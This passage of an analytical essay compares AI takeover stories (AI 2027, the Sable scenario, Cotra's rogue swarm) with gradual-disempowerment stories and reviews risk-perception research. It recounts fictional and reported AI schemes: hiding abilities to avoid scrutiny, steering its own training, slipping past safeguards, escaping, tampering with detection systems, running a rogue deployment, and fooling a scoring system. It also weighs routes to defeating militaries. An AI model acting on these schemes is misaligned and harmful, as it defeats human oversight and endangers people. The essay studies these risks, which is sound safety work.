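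In August 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again and judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90% of the pace in the story. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group also changed its model to allow for the time it takes to train a new system, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. In the story, China pulls its AI companies together into one national effort in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this and counted it as a clear miss.

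Lifland also now thinks several companies will probably stay close together, whereas the story has one clear leader. He said the team had begun to suspect this before publication, but changing it would have affected the whole scenario. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a variant by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which starts with a four-way race. Lifland was unsure how the presence of several rivals would affect a takeover. Loyal AI systems at one company might help catch a disloyal one at another, but misaligned systems might also cooperate.

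The AI Futures Project's next major scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe an AI that escapes much earlier. The AI is Sable, a new model at a fictional company called Galvanic.

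Sable has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic sets it to work on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips, and it produces more than a trillion units of thought, each a long list of numbers. By the book's calculation, if each unit were worth only one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to get through them.

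The turning point comes during this run. Galvanic has trained its models not to try to escape and has tested its safeguards on earlier ones. But Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that it starts reasoning in something like a new language, and an alarm that should go off does not. Sable knows that Galvanic will use its answers to train it further the next day. While solving the problems, it repeats certain thoughts so that the training will strengthen them in every future copy. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants", according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hiding this ability to avoid scrutiny is a small example of the skeleton's second step.

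After Sable escapes, its copies break back into Galvanic, which is about to release a smaller model, and replace that model with one they made. Sable also builds a specialised version of itself for biomedicine. It causes a pandemic in several waves, and people turn to AI for treatments and to replace lost workers. Eventually Sable becomes superintelligent and no longer needs humans, and everyone dies.

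In this plot, nearly everything depends on the first day. A new training method has to produce abilities that nobody predicted, and safeguards that worked on weaker models have to fail without anyone noticing. Sable then has to stay hidden long enough to build strength. Yudkowsky and Soares chose Galvanic's level of care partly for the sake of the story. They write in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that a reckless company might have made readers think the AI won only because the authors were cynical. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* they add that a more careful company would only have delayed the escape until AI was smarter, and that such a story would have been less realistic and harder to write.

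The pace is also a compromise. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself and got a superintelligence almost at once. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they chose an especially slow and understandable version because a faster one would have felt less plausible to readers, and because they wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. Readers can therefore infer little from the story's pace about how fast they think a takeover would be.

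*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers its plot as an example, and SuperSummary's study guide gives the title of this part of the book as "One Extinction Scenario". The details can change a good deal without affecting the outcome. For a 40-minute video, AI in Context rewrote Sable to be more like current models, so that it reasons in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. The makers wanted to show that the danger does not require a major breakthrough in how AI systems work.

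### Cotra's rogue swarm

Ajeya Cotra's account is only a few paragraphs long and starts from a real event, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studying how people might lose control of AI, and helped investigate the attack. In a blog post that August, Cotra sketched what a later group of agents might do.

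In this story, a swarm of AI agents first sets up a "rogue deployment", meaning it keeps running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge or control. The swarm recruits newer and more capable models, tries to give them its aims, and tampers with the systems that might detect it. With each generation of models, it grows larger and harder to find. Meanwhile, the company keeps handing its work to AI, until the swarm controls both the company and the design of future models.

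*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes and disputes a passage in which, by that time, "governments and militaries may fully depend on these systems". The swarm could then seize hard power, which in practice means military force.

The rogue deployment is the turning point and the only step with a date. Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be capable of it within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She did not say when a takeover might happen. She also wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She was comparing it with the much smaller cheating that people had seen from AI systems half a year earlier, not giving a probability.

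Cotra's plot works only if the company fails to notice the swarm while several generations of models appear, each generation joins the swarm instead of reporting it, and governments come to depend on the company's systems. The last step, seizing military force, is the least developed, since she does not say how the swarm would do it. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, lists three possibilities: taking over existing weapons, building new ones, and persuading or threatening armed forces into standing down. He considers all of them unlikely.

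Cotra says only that it seems plausible events could spiral this far. She is warning about timing. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, she said that the July incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents in that incident were trying to fool an automated scoring system, and a future swarm that set out to fool human investigators could hide much better.

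### How much people hand over first

| Story | Turning point | Time span | What people hand over to AI before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Under three months from the vote to the loss of control, then two and a half years to the killing | AI research, then political advice, weapons and factories |
| Sable | Sable's reasoning slips past the safeguards | Sixteen hours, then long enough for a pandemic in several waves | Little before the escape, and much more during the pandemic |
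| Cotra's swarm | Agents set up a rogue deployment | Six months until it is possible, then unspecified | Most of the company's work, then much of the government's and the military's |

Only Sable escapes human control without people first giving it much responsibility. In the other two stories, humans hand over work for the same reasons as in gradual stories, and the takeover depends on that handover. Cotra's swarm, for example, could not run a company whose staff still did the work themselves.

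The overlap is greatest in *AI 2027*. By the end of 2029, most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people either live on a generous income or go through the motions of their old jobs. They have no power, and hardly anyone objects. This could pass for a gradual story that ran unusually fast, except that an AI system intended the outcome and has been hiding its intentions since 2027. People who tried to take back control would therefore face an enemy as well as an economy that no longer needed them.

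## Why do gradual stories seem plausible yet fail to alarm?

Readers of a gradual story already know most of its steps from the news. Companies replace staff with machines, lobby against rules that cost them money, and meet their targets in ways that defeat the targets' purpose. Few of the steps require an AI system to do anything exotic, and most don't require it to be malicious. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch suggests that readers who find the Production Web "not-too-hard to envision" probably recognise the market forces behind it.

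The people in these stories also make sensible choices, because a bank or a country that refuses to automate loses business to its rivals. Most readers can imagine giving in too, so no step seems too foolish to believe.

Readers may not find the endings of gradual stories plausible. Someone might accept what a story says about wages and lobbying but not believe that factories would eventually use up the oxygen. Kulveit and colleagues expected some people to doubt that humans could lose control of their own civilisation, because new technology has usually made people better off. When people call a gradual story plausible, they may mean only that they believe its familiar steps.

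### Nobody to blame and nothing to demand

A common explanation is that gradual stories fail to alarm because they have no villain. Critch offers two explanations for why everyone dies in the Production Web, and neither gives readers anyone to fear. We can blame the combined behaviour of many people and machines, none of which was the main cause, or the competitive pressure that made humans lose control and eventually die out.

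Gradual stories also make it hard to know what to ask for. If one AI system is the danger, people can demand that its makers switch it off. Critch's remedy for competitive pressure is harder to campaign for. He proposes reducing the pressure to a more tolerable level, and adds that someone still has to work out what level would be tolerable in each industry.

Some critics have told Critch that the problem makes no sense to them because they can't see how he proposes to solve it. He answers that bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. He is right, but readers who can't think of anything to do about a problem may still find it easier to ignore.

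The evidence that gradual stories fail to alarm because they lack a villain is mostly intuition. People got very angry with tobacco companies, which had ordinary commercial motives, so a story doesn't need a scheming machine to provoke a reaction. A writer could test the explanation by adding a villain to the Production Web without changing its plot, such as an executive who knows where automation is heading and lobbies for it anyway. If the explanation is right, that version should alarm people more.

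### No date on the calendar

Gradual stories also lack a deadline, and a slow change that nobody is trying to cause seems to leave more time to act. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks whether people could respond to the problems as they emerge. He contrasts them with an AI takeover, or a coup by humans who use AI. Preventing those dangers is urgent now because powerful AI systems or people will be trying to bring them about, and by the time they are apparent it may be too late.

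Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people become less able to respond while they wait, but they can't say when the last chance to act will come. So even a reader who fully accepts their argument has no particular reason to act this year rather than next.

Experimental evidence suggests that people take a change more seriously when they think they see a break in it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. Some participants saw a graph of the average winter temperature in each year from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, and the underlying change was steady in all of them.

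Participants then rated how much climate change had affected Townsville, from 1 to 10. Those who saw the temperature data averaged 6.6, and those who saw the lake data averaged 7.5. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the lake group would give the higher rating roughly three times in five. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The result held up when the researchers used records from five real lakes, with averages of 6.7 for the temperature group and 7.8 for the lake group.

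In a further experiment, the researchers asked 398 people whether the pattern in the data clearly shifted at any point. The underlying trend had no such shift, but 73% of the lake group and 56% of the temperature group saw one. People who saw a shift rated the impact of climate change at 7.6 on average, compared with 6.7 for everyone else. This difference may partly be because people who already thought the impact was severe were readier to see a shift.

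Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a statistical model that searches a series of data for the year in which it changed. For each year, the model uses the rule

P(change in that year | data) ∝ P(data | change in that year) × P(change in that year).

The last term is the same for every year because the model starts by treating every year as equally likely to be when the change happened. The estimate therefore depends on how well the data fit one pattern before a given year and a different pattern after it. Temperatures vary from year to year, so the model can treat a slow rise as part of the usual scatter. But a lake either freezes or doesn't, so the model can account for a growing number of ice-free winters only by a change in the chance of freezing. Its estimates therefore cluster around particular years, even though they follow correctly from its assumptions.

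People may also have reacted to the lake because losing a skating season is sad. To test this, the researchers showed 200 more people the same lake graph with the labels "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The duller labels made some difference when the trend was hard to see, but little when it was clear.

Of the slow-change experiments, this one is the most like reading a story, because participants saw eighty years of history in one sitting and knew how it ended. But they rated how much a town had changed, not how worried they were. The score of 6.6 also shows that people who saw only the gradual graph still thought the town had changed a good deal. In another of the experiments, people who saw only the gradual graph gave higher ratings than people who saw no data. If stories about AI work the same way, a gradual one should still alarm readers, though somewhat less than a sudden one.

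### Getting used to it

People may also stop noticing a slow change because they keep revising their idea of what is normal. Researchers often call this the "boiling frog" effect, after an apocryphal frog that stays in slowly heating water.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how long unusual weather remains worth mentioning. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, then compared the counts with local temperatures that week and over the previous 15 years.

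People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But after more than five straight years of unusual cold in a county, people there no longer posted more about it. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate was less precise. People appeared to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

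People might have stopped remarking on extreme temperatures because they had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats. To check, the researchers scored the mood of social media posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, so the temperatures still bothered people who had stopped remarking on them.

People who compare the present only with recent years can miss a very large change. Suppose that something rises by one unit a year, and people compare each year with the average from two to eight years earlier. That average is always five units below the present, so the change feels the same in year 50 as it did in year 10, even though the total rise has reached 50 units by year 50. Moore and colleagues projected US temperatures through this century under a high-emissions scenario and found that people would still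 experience about a quarter of years as cooler than normal.

This works only if the change is slow relative to how far back people remember. In the earlier invented market, the automated firms' share rises by only 7 percentage points in the first five years, which people might well ignore. In the fastest five years it rises by about 22 points, and anyone who remembers the market five years earlier would notice. Moore and colleagues also caution that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and fires than to average temperatures. Gradual stories can include shocks too, such as Christiano's automated company that disappears with its investors' money.

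The Twitter data give some reason to believe that people living through a slow loss of control, like the characters in a gradual story, might not object. They are weaker evidence about readers, who get through thirty years in ten minutes and have no time to get used to anything. Habit could still affect readers, though, because they live in a world where the early steps have already happened. A story that opens with software writing most of a company's code might have been unsettling in 2015, but now it sounds ordinary.

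A third experiment would be very relevant if we could trust it. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. They earned more by approving high estimates, but risked a fine if a random check showed that the estimate was badly wrong. Half of them saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11, while the other half saw them stay near $10 for ten rounds and then jump to $14. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

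Bazerman no longer stands by these results. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website that documents where the data in Francesca Gino's joint papers came from, that a direct replication he took part in did not confirm the original findings. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after accusations that she had falsified data in four studies, as Carapezza (2025) reported for GBH News. Gino denies wrongdoing, according to Poets&Quants' *After losing tenure Francesco Gino maintains her innocence* (2025). Whether or not the accusations are true, the failed replication is enough reason not to rely on the penny jar results.

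In a separate experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at double the rate of the others. The underlying paper, *The slippery slope*, attributes this to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why their usual standards don't apply. The finding supports the idea that decent people, such as the manager who automates one more department, could take part in a gradual catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why someone reading about the manager would stay calm.

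### Life gets better first

In most gradual stories, people enjoy themselves for years. The Production Web, for instance, brings them cheap goods and comfortable retirements. Moore's Twitter users still felt worse in extreme weather after they had stopped talking about it, whereas the Production Web's customers feel better. A researcher who tracked the customers' mood would therefore conclude that everything was fine.

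These benefits may also remove the harms that readers know to look for. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on AI and political power, observes that people who discuss AI taking jobs mainly worry about poverty and meaning. It argues that more of them should worry about losing the leverage that comes from being needed. A reader with only the usual worries will be reassured to learn that everyone in the story gets a good income. Loss of meaning is still a serious concern, but few people would call it a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

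This explanation comes from essays, and it would be easy to test. Researchers could give one group Critch's original Production Web story and another a version in which prices stay high and the workers leave with nothing, with humanity dying the same way in both. If the benefits keep readers calm, the second group should be more worried.

### Perhaps the outcome is acceptable

Some people are calm about gradual stories because they doubt that the ending is bad. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objected in an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that the word "disempowerment" covers very different futures. In one of them, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living. Barnett thought this future was acceptable and more or less what we should expect, and that much worse ones were less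 likely. On this view, showing that humans will lose power is not enough to show that anything bad will happen.

Barnett set out the case more fully in January 2025, in a comment on a forum post announcing *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that groups often lose relative power when an economy grows, as the English aristocracy lost much of its relative power in the industrial revolution. Few people now regret this. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become poorer, and most other people became better off. Humans could likewise trade with AI systems that have different goals, and both sides could gain. People who no longer worked could live from their property, as many retired people do now. Barnett added that AI systems may themselves have interests that count morally. We think it is good for children to grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully, and he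 thinks the same could apply to AI.

People can lose power while getting richer. Suppose that humans own 90% of the world's capital and AI systems own 10%, and that, after spending, human-owned capital grows by 5% a year and AI-owned capital by 10%. Humans would own a little under half of all capital after 50 years and about 8% after 100 years, but that 8% would be worth more than 130 times what they started with.

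Kulveit and colleagues use the same aristocrats as a warning. In an interview that Robert Wiblin posted, Duvenaud added that the aristocrats could see what was happening, and that kings, who once had absolute power, ended up as figureheads. If people in such strong positions could not keep their power, ordinary shareholders may not either.

Barnett could reply that aristocrats still lived comfortably, and so could we. The disagreement is then about whether humans would be allowed to keep their 8%. He thinks the law could protect it, since each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, and we don't live in fear that everyone else will rob us. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the law protects ordinary people largely because states and employers need them. Retired people may not be useful to the state, but judges and police officers have parents and expect to retire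 themselves. AI systems that ran the courts and the police would have no such reason to respect a pension. If they could also make better use of the land and energy that humans rely on, they would have a motive to take both.

The example of the aristocrats doesn't settle this question, because the people who overtook them were also human and needed the same laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is pessimistic. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, he describes humans voluntarily giving AI more and more power, and thinks they probably wouldn't survive the result for long.

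Others are hopeful for a different reason. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that share human aims, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI systems aligned with human values might decide how to distribute resources among people in one possible future economy. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post that discusses this idea, compares such an AI to both a loving parent and a benevolent dictator. Readers who agree about every event in the story may still feel grateful if they think of the parent or alarmed if they think of the dictator.

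Barnett and Davidson have noticed the slow change and judged it, unlike people who fail to notice it. A more vivid story would alarm them only if it also gave them a reason to think that humans would lose what they own, or that the AI systems in charge would have bad aims. But they are two specialists, so we can't infer from their views how many ordinary readers stay calm for the same reason.

### How informed people avoid the argument

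Kulveit's less flattering explanation is that people avoid engaging with gradual disempowerment. In February 2025, after about a year and a half of conversations about it, he described several ways they did so. These were thoughtful people who did not doubt that AI would improve and could discuss other existential risks from AI without difficulty.

He called one of these habits a "shell game", after the trick in which a pea always turns out to be under a different cup. Suppose that Clara explains the argument to Ben, an economist. She begins with wages, saying that people will lose their economic power when machines do their work. Ben replies that the state will tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. Clara asks why a government would keep doing that once it no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. Ben says that voters in a democratic culture would never tolerate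 such a government. Clara points out that AI systems would by then be producing most of what those voters read and watch. Ben suggests that people could pay for independent newspapers, but they would need money for that, which brings the conversation back to wages.

Each of Ben's answers is reasonable, since states do redistribute income and culture does restrain governments. But he always relies on an institution that he isn't examining at the time, and Clara claims that all of them weaken for the same reason. If the economy, the state and culture each had an independent 50% chance of failing people, all three would fail together one time in eight. If they always stood or fell together, it would be one time in two. Ben assumes something close to the first case without saying so, while Clara assumes the second and has to show that it is true.

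The "flinch" Kulveit describes is a change of subject. A researcher nods along while Kulveit explains how people could lose their economic importance, then avoids what this implies for the state or for culture, preferring to discuss details of the economic model, such as whether machines will ever give better massages than humans. Others decide they have heard it before and say he is describing a multipolar scenario or retelling Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems.

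Alignment researchers often said that future AI would either be aligned and solve gradual disempowerment for us, or be misaligned, in which case we would be doomed anyway. Kulveit replied that we should ask whom this AI will be aligned to. A powerful company or government will probably have made it, and weaker AI systems will already have changed how that institution works and reduced its need for people. He conceded that gradual disempowerment matters most in worlds where a rapid loss of control doesn't happen first.

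He suspected that careers and funding play a part. AI companies' plans are mostly about the technical risks, and people who have spent years on those risks have little to gain from a problem that calls for other skills. One commenter who works on technical alignment had many ideas about how to align AI systems and none about gradual disempowerment, and he noticed in himself an impulse to dismiss the second problem so that he could get on with the first. He also thought that continuing his alignment research was the right decision for him, because it was going well.

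These are one author's observations about people who did not react to his argument as he had hoped. Kulveit himself called the account subjective, though his co-authors had sometimes noticed similar patterns, and he ended by saying he didn't know what was really going on. His categories also make it easy to mistake disagreement for avoidance. Ben might be right that the state would protect people, and if he is, Clara can't refute him by calling his answer a shell game.

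If Kulveit's descriptions are accurate, they also count against the usual claim about gradual stories. Ben accepts that machines will take over most work, but he isn't alarmed because he thinks something will stop this from becoming a catastrophe.

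## Why do sudden stories alarm readers yet seem far-fetched?

When Ben hears a gradual story, he can hope that voters or the state will step in, because nobody in the story is trying to stop them. A sudden story removes this hope, because the AI has thought about everyone who might step in and waits until they can't. A sudden story may also come with a date, which the Production Web lacks. A parent who reads *AI 2027* can work out how old their children will be when Consensus-1 releases its biological weapons in mid-2030.

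In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why people fear some hazards much more than others. They had people rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new each one was, whether people chose to run the risk, and how many it might kill at once. They then condensed more than 50,000 ratings into a few broad factors using factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds which qualities tend to rise and fall together.

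One of these factors was dread. A hazard scored high on dread if it seemed deadly, hard to control and able to kill many people at once. The higher a hazard scored, the riskier people thought it was, and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. A second factor covered hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. Nuclear power scored high on both.

An AI takeover presumably would too. But a gradual loss of control is also new and hard to observe, so the two stories should differ mainly in dread. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* compares plane crashes with heart disease. Heart disease kills hundreds of thousands more people, but one at a time and in different places, and people fear it less. The Production Web and Consensus-1 both kill everyone, but the deaths in the Production Web are more spread out, like those from heart disease.

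We can't tell from Slovic's ratings which quality makes a risk frightening, because nuclear power and an AI takeover each differ from bicycles in many ways. The evidence about malice is better, because researchers have varied the malice while keeping the harm the same.

### Harm that somebody intended

Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske ran these experiments for *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In the first, 80 people read about the head of a company whose poor investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that the employees would work harder for profits in future. The loss of pay was the same, but people who thought it was deliberate rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

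Ratings of harm are partly a matter of opinion, so another experiment asked participants to estimate a sum that had a right answer. They read about a town that had run short of water, then watched a list of the costs, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, go by quickly on a screen and estimated the total. The true figure was $2,862. On average, people who thought a drought had caused the shortage guessed $2,753, while those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water guessed $5,120, 79% too high.

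The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a version of the study that gave people a separate space for punitive damages, in case they had been inflating the costs to punish the person they blamed. They still overestimated the costs, and offering them money for accuracy didn't eliminate the overestimates either. Ames and Fiske concluded that people who want to blame someone build a case against him, and in their data the wish to blame accounted for the whole effect.

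Legal training doesn't seem to stop intent from affecting how severe a harm looks. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated intentional harms as worse than accidental harms of matching severity. The judges and attorneys rated the accidental harms as milder than other people did but rated the intentional ones about the same, so their gap was, if anything, wider.

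Agent-4's scheming probably makes the sudden story more alarming, but the experiments support this only loosely. They were about human wrongdoers, and if the effect depends on wanting to blame someone, it may be weaker when the culprit is a machine. Or readers may blame the company that built it. Readers also can't exaggerate the harm much when everyone dies. Intention should matter more in stories with survivors, where readers have to decide how bad it is to be comfortable and powerless.

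Alarm of this kind is a poor guide to how dangerous something is. Ames and Fiske worried that governments spend too much on preventing deliberate harms, such as terrorism, and too little on global warming and malnutrition. A reader who fears Agent-4 more than the Production Web could be making the same mistake.

### Could an AI system beat an army?

A sudden story can frighten people who don't think it could happen. In October 2026, Steckler gave military reasons for doubting such stories. By then AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into companies. He agreed that this was serious but doubted that it would lead to physical force. For that, he argued, an AI system would have to seek that kind of power, and humans would have to be careless enough to let it get close. It would also need a way to defeat armed forces or keep them from fighting, and he considered three possibilities.

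An AI could take over weapons that already exist. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, but most of its equipment is locked up, needs people to operate it and has no connection to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of the military's "AI-enabled" drones have human pilots, and somebody has to switch the drones on or load them onto a catapult.

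The military would therefore have to replace much of this equipment before an AI system could use it, and it replaces equipment slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns had made them obsolete. The command system for nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Alternatively, the AI system could build its own arsenal, using automated factories or people it had persuaded to help. Steckler objects that this would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to AI. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, argues similarly in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that building a machine civilisation would mean moving huge quantities of material around the world, and that somebody would probably notice preparations for a simultaneous attack on every continent.

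The third possibility is that armies don't fight. An AI system might threaten or persuade leaders into ordering them to stand down, or it might control something so dangerous that nobody dares resist, such as the nuclear arsenal. To seize the arsenal, it would have to get past the same locks and isolated computers as before. Persuasion needs much less hardware, but the leaders have to give the order and their subordinates have to obey it.

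Steckler's facts are a good answer to anyone who imagines an AI system hacking the Pentagon and switching off the tanks. They are a weaker answer to *AI 2027* or the Sable story, in which the AI uses disease, because securing weapons doesn't protect soldiers from a virus. The robots in *AI 2027* don't have to be built in secret either, because two governments in an arms race want them. Steckler thinks a military is unlikely to hand over so much control even under that pressure. This is a disagreement about how governments behave, which can't be settled by counting tanks.

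Kaveh's point about materials is stronger. An AI system that killed everyone would have to keep power stations and chip factories running afterwards, which is why Consensus-1 waits until its robots can run them without people. If the robots took thirty years to build instead of two or three, the plan would have far more time to go wrong.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Steckler grants that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he thinks takeover is improbable because of the "compounding unlikelihood" of everything that would have to happen.

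Suppose a takeover requires six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of all six is 0.8^6, or 26%. Someone who believes in sudden stories can instead suppose there are ten routes to a takeover, each with only a 3% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^10, which is also 26%. A writer can make the same risk feel remote by listing every step an AI must complete, or close by listing every route people must block.

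Both calculations wrongly assume that the items are independent. An AI system clever enough to hide its aims is probably also good at hacking and at persuading generals. For example, there might be a 75% chance that future AI is very capable and gets through each step 95% of the time, and a 25% chance that it is limited and gets through each step only 35% of the time. Each step by itself would still have an 80% chance, but the chance of all six would now be 0.75 × 0.95^6 + 0.25 × 0.35^6, or 55%.

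Routes are also linked, which has the opposite effect. Imagine that all ten routes need an AI system that wants power, that there is a 10% chance of anyone building one, and that if someone does, each route would work 30% of the time. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1 × (1 − 0.7^10), or just under 10%.

| | If independent | If linked as above |
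|---|---|---|
| Six steps, 80% each | 26% | 55% |
| Ten routes, 3% each | 26% | 10% |

Multiplying the percentages is still correct if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Such chances are hard to estimate. When asked whether an AI system could talk a general into standing down, most people will picture today's chatbots, when they should picture a system that has already fooled its makers and taken over their company.

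People disagree about how closely the steps are linked. In the comments on *The bullseye framework*, a post arguing against AI doom, one commenter expected general-purpose AI to improve at most tasks together, as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another replied that abilities are correlated in humans too, yet the odds of finding one person who outperforms 99.9% of workers in every relevant field are astronomically low. That comparison seems to underestimate the AI, because a person has only one lifetime to learn a trade, whereas Sable makes a second version of itself to do the biology.

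An AI system could also change its plan. If it could retry each failed step once by another method, again with an 80% chance of success, each of the six steps would have a 96% chance of success and the whole plan 78%. But retries help most with steps that can fail without being noticed. A failed attempt to subvert an army might be the system's last, and the defenders can change their plans too.

*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* points out another weakness of lists of steps, which is that a forecast that breaks a catastrophe into claims that must all be true can miss dangers that don't fit the list. Lists of routes avoid this by allowing more than one way for things to go wrong, though someone still has to estimate a probability for each route. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) examined ways a small group of humans might use AI to take control of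 the future. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys the people in charge of it, nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 23%. The ranges were wide, and the estimate combined gut feeling with a simple model that also relied on gut feeling.

In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) objects that such figures give an illusion of precision. We can calculate the odds of winning a lottery, but we have no past cases from which to calculate the odds of human extinction. Gunitsky doesn't mind people giving a number as long as everyone understands that it expresses how confident the person giving it feels. The 80% and the 3% also express degrees of confidence.

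### When detail helps and when it hurts

Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only "two or three vague paragraphs" on the killing. People who write these stories often defend the vagueness by comparing the AI to a chess grandmaster, who you can be sure will beat you even if you don't know which moves she will play. Kaveh replies that the physical world is unlike chess, because an AI can't move steel across an ocean faster than ships can carry it, however intelligent it is, and some things are impossible at any level of intelligence.

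The obvious remedy is to supply the missing details, and there is good evidence that details can make a story more believable than it should be. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended, and their average was 0.47%.

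The second group's event can't be the likelier one, because relations are suspended in every future in which there is both an invasion and a suspension. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. Students made the same error with natural disasters, giving an average chance of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from how readily an invasion would lead to a diplomatic break, which is easy to judge, and then make too little allowance for the chance that there is no invasion. The post *Conjunction Fallacy* invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

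Kaveh and Steckler find *AI 2027* hard to believe despite its detail, which seems odd if detail is so persuasive. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's other results suggest why. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students mistakenly gave a higher figure for the second question. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 31% made this mistake. When the questions were about numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, 25% did, and with both changes the figure fell to 11%. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that many supposed biases disappear when people think in counts like these. Collins goes through this dispute point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

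Someone who reads *AI 2027* in one sitting is like the students who answered straight away. Each event explains the next, and the ending seems to follow. Someone who stops at each event to ask exactly how it would happen is more like the students who had to think about age first, and every added detail gives them one more thing to doubt. We should therefore expect detail to make the scenario more convincing to people reading for the story and less convincing to people checking it, as officials and engineers who check plans for a living often will.

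The kind of detail matters too. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an act seem likelier if the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted. The committee vote in *AI 2027* meets all three conditions. Officials who fear China decide to keep using an AI system they have reason to distrust, which is easy to believe once someone has suggested it. Nanotechnology explains how an AI system might kill everyone, but it doesn't seem likely to most readers, so mentioning it may make the story less believable than giving no method.

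A reader may be right to become more worried after reading a detailed story. Anna learned from the sudden story that an AI system might hide its aims, so it was reasonable for her to raise her estimate. But she would be wrong to think this particular story more likely than a takeover by any route.

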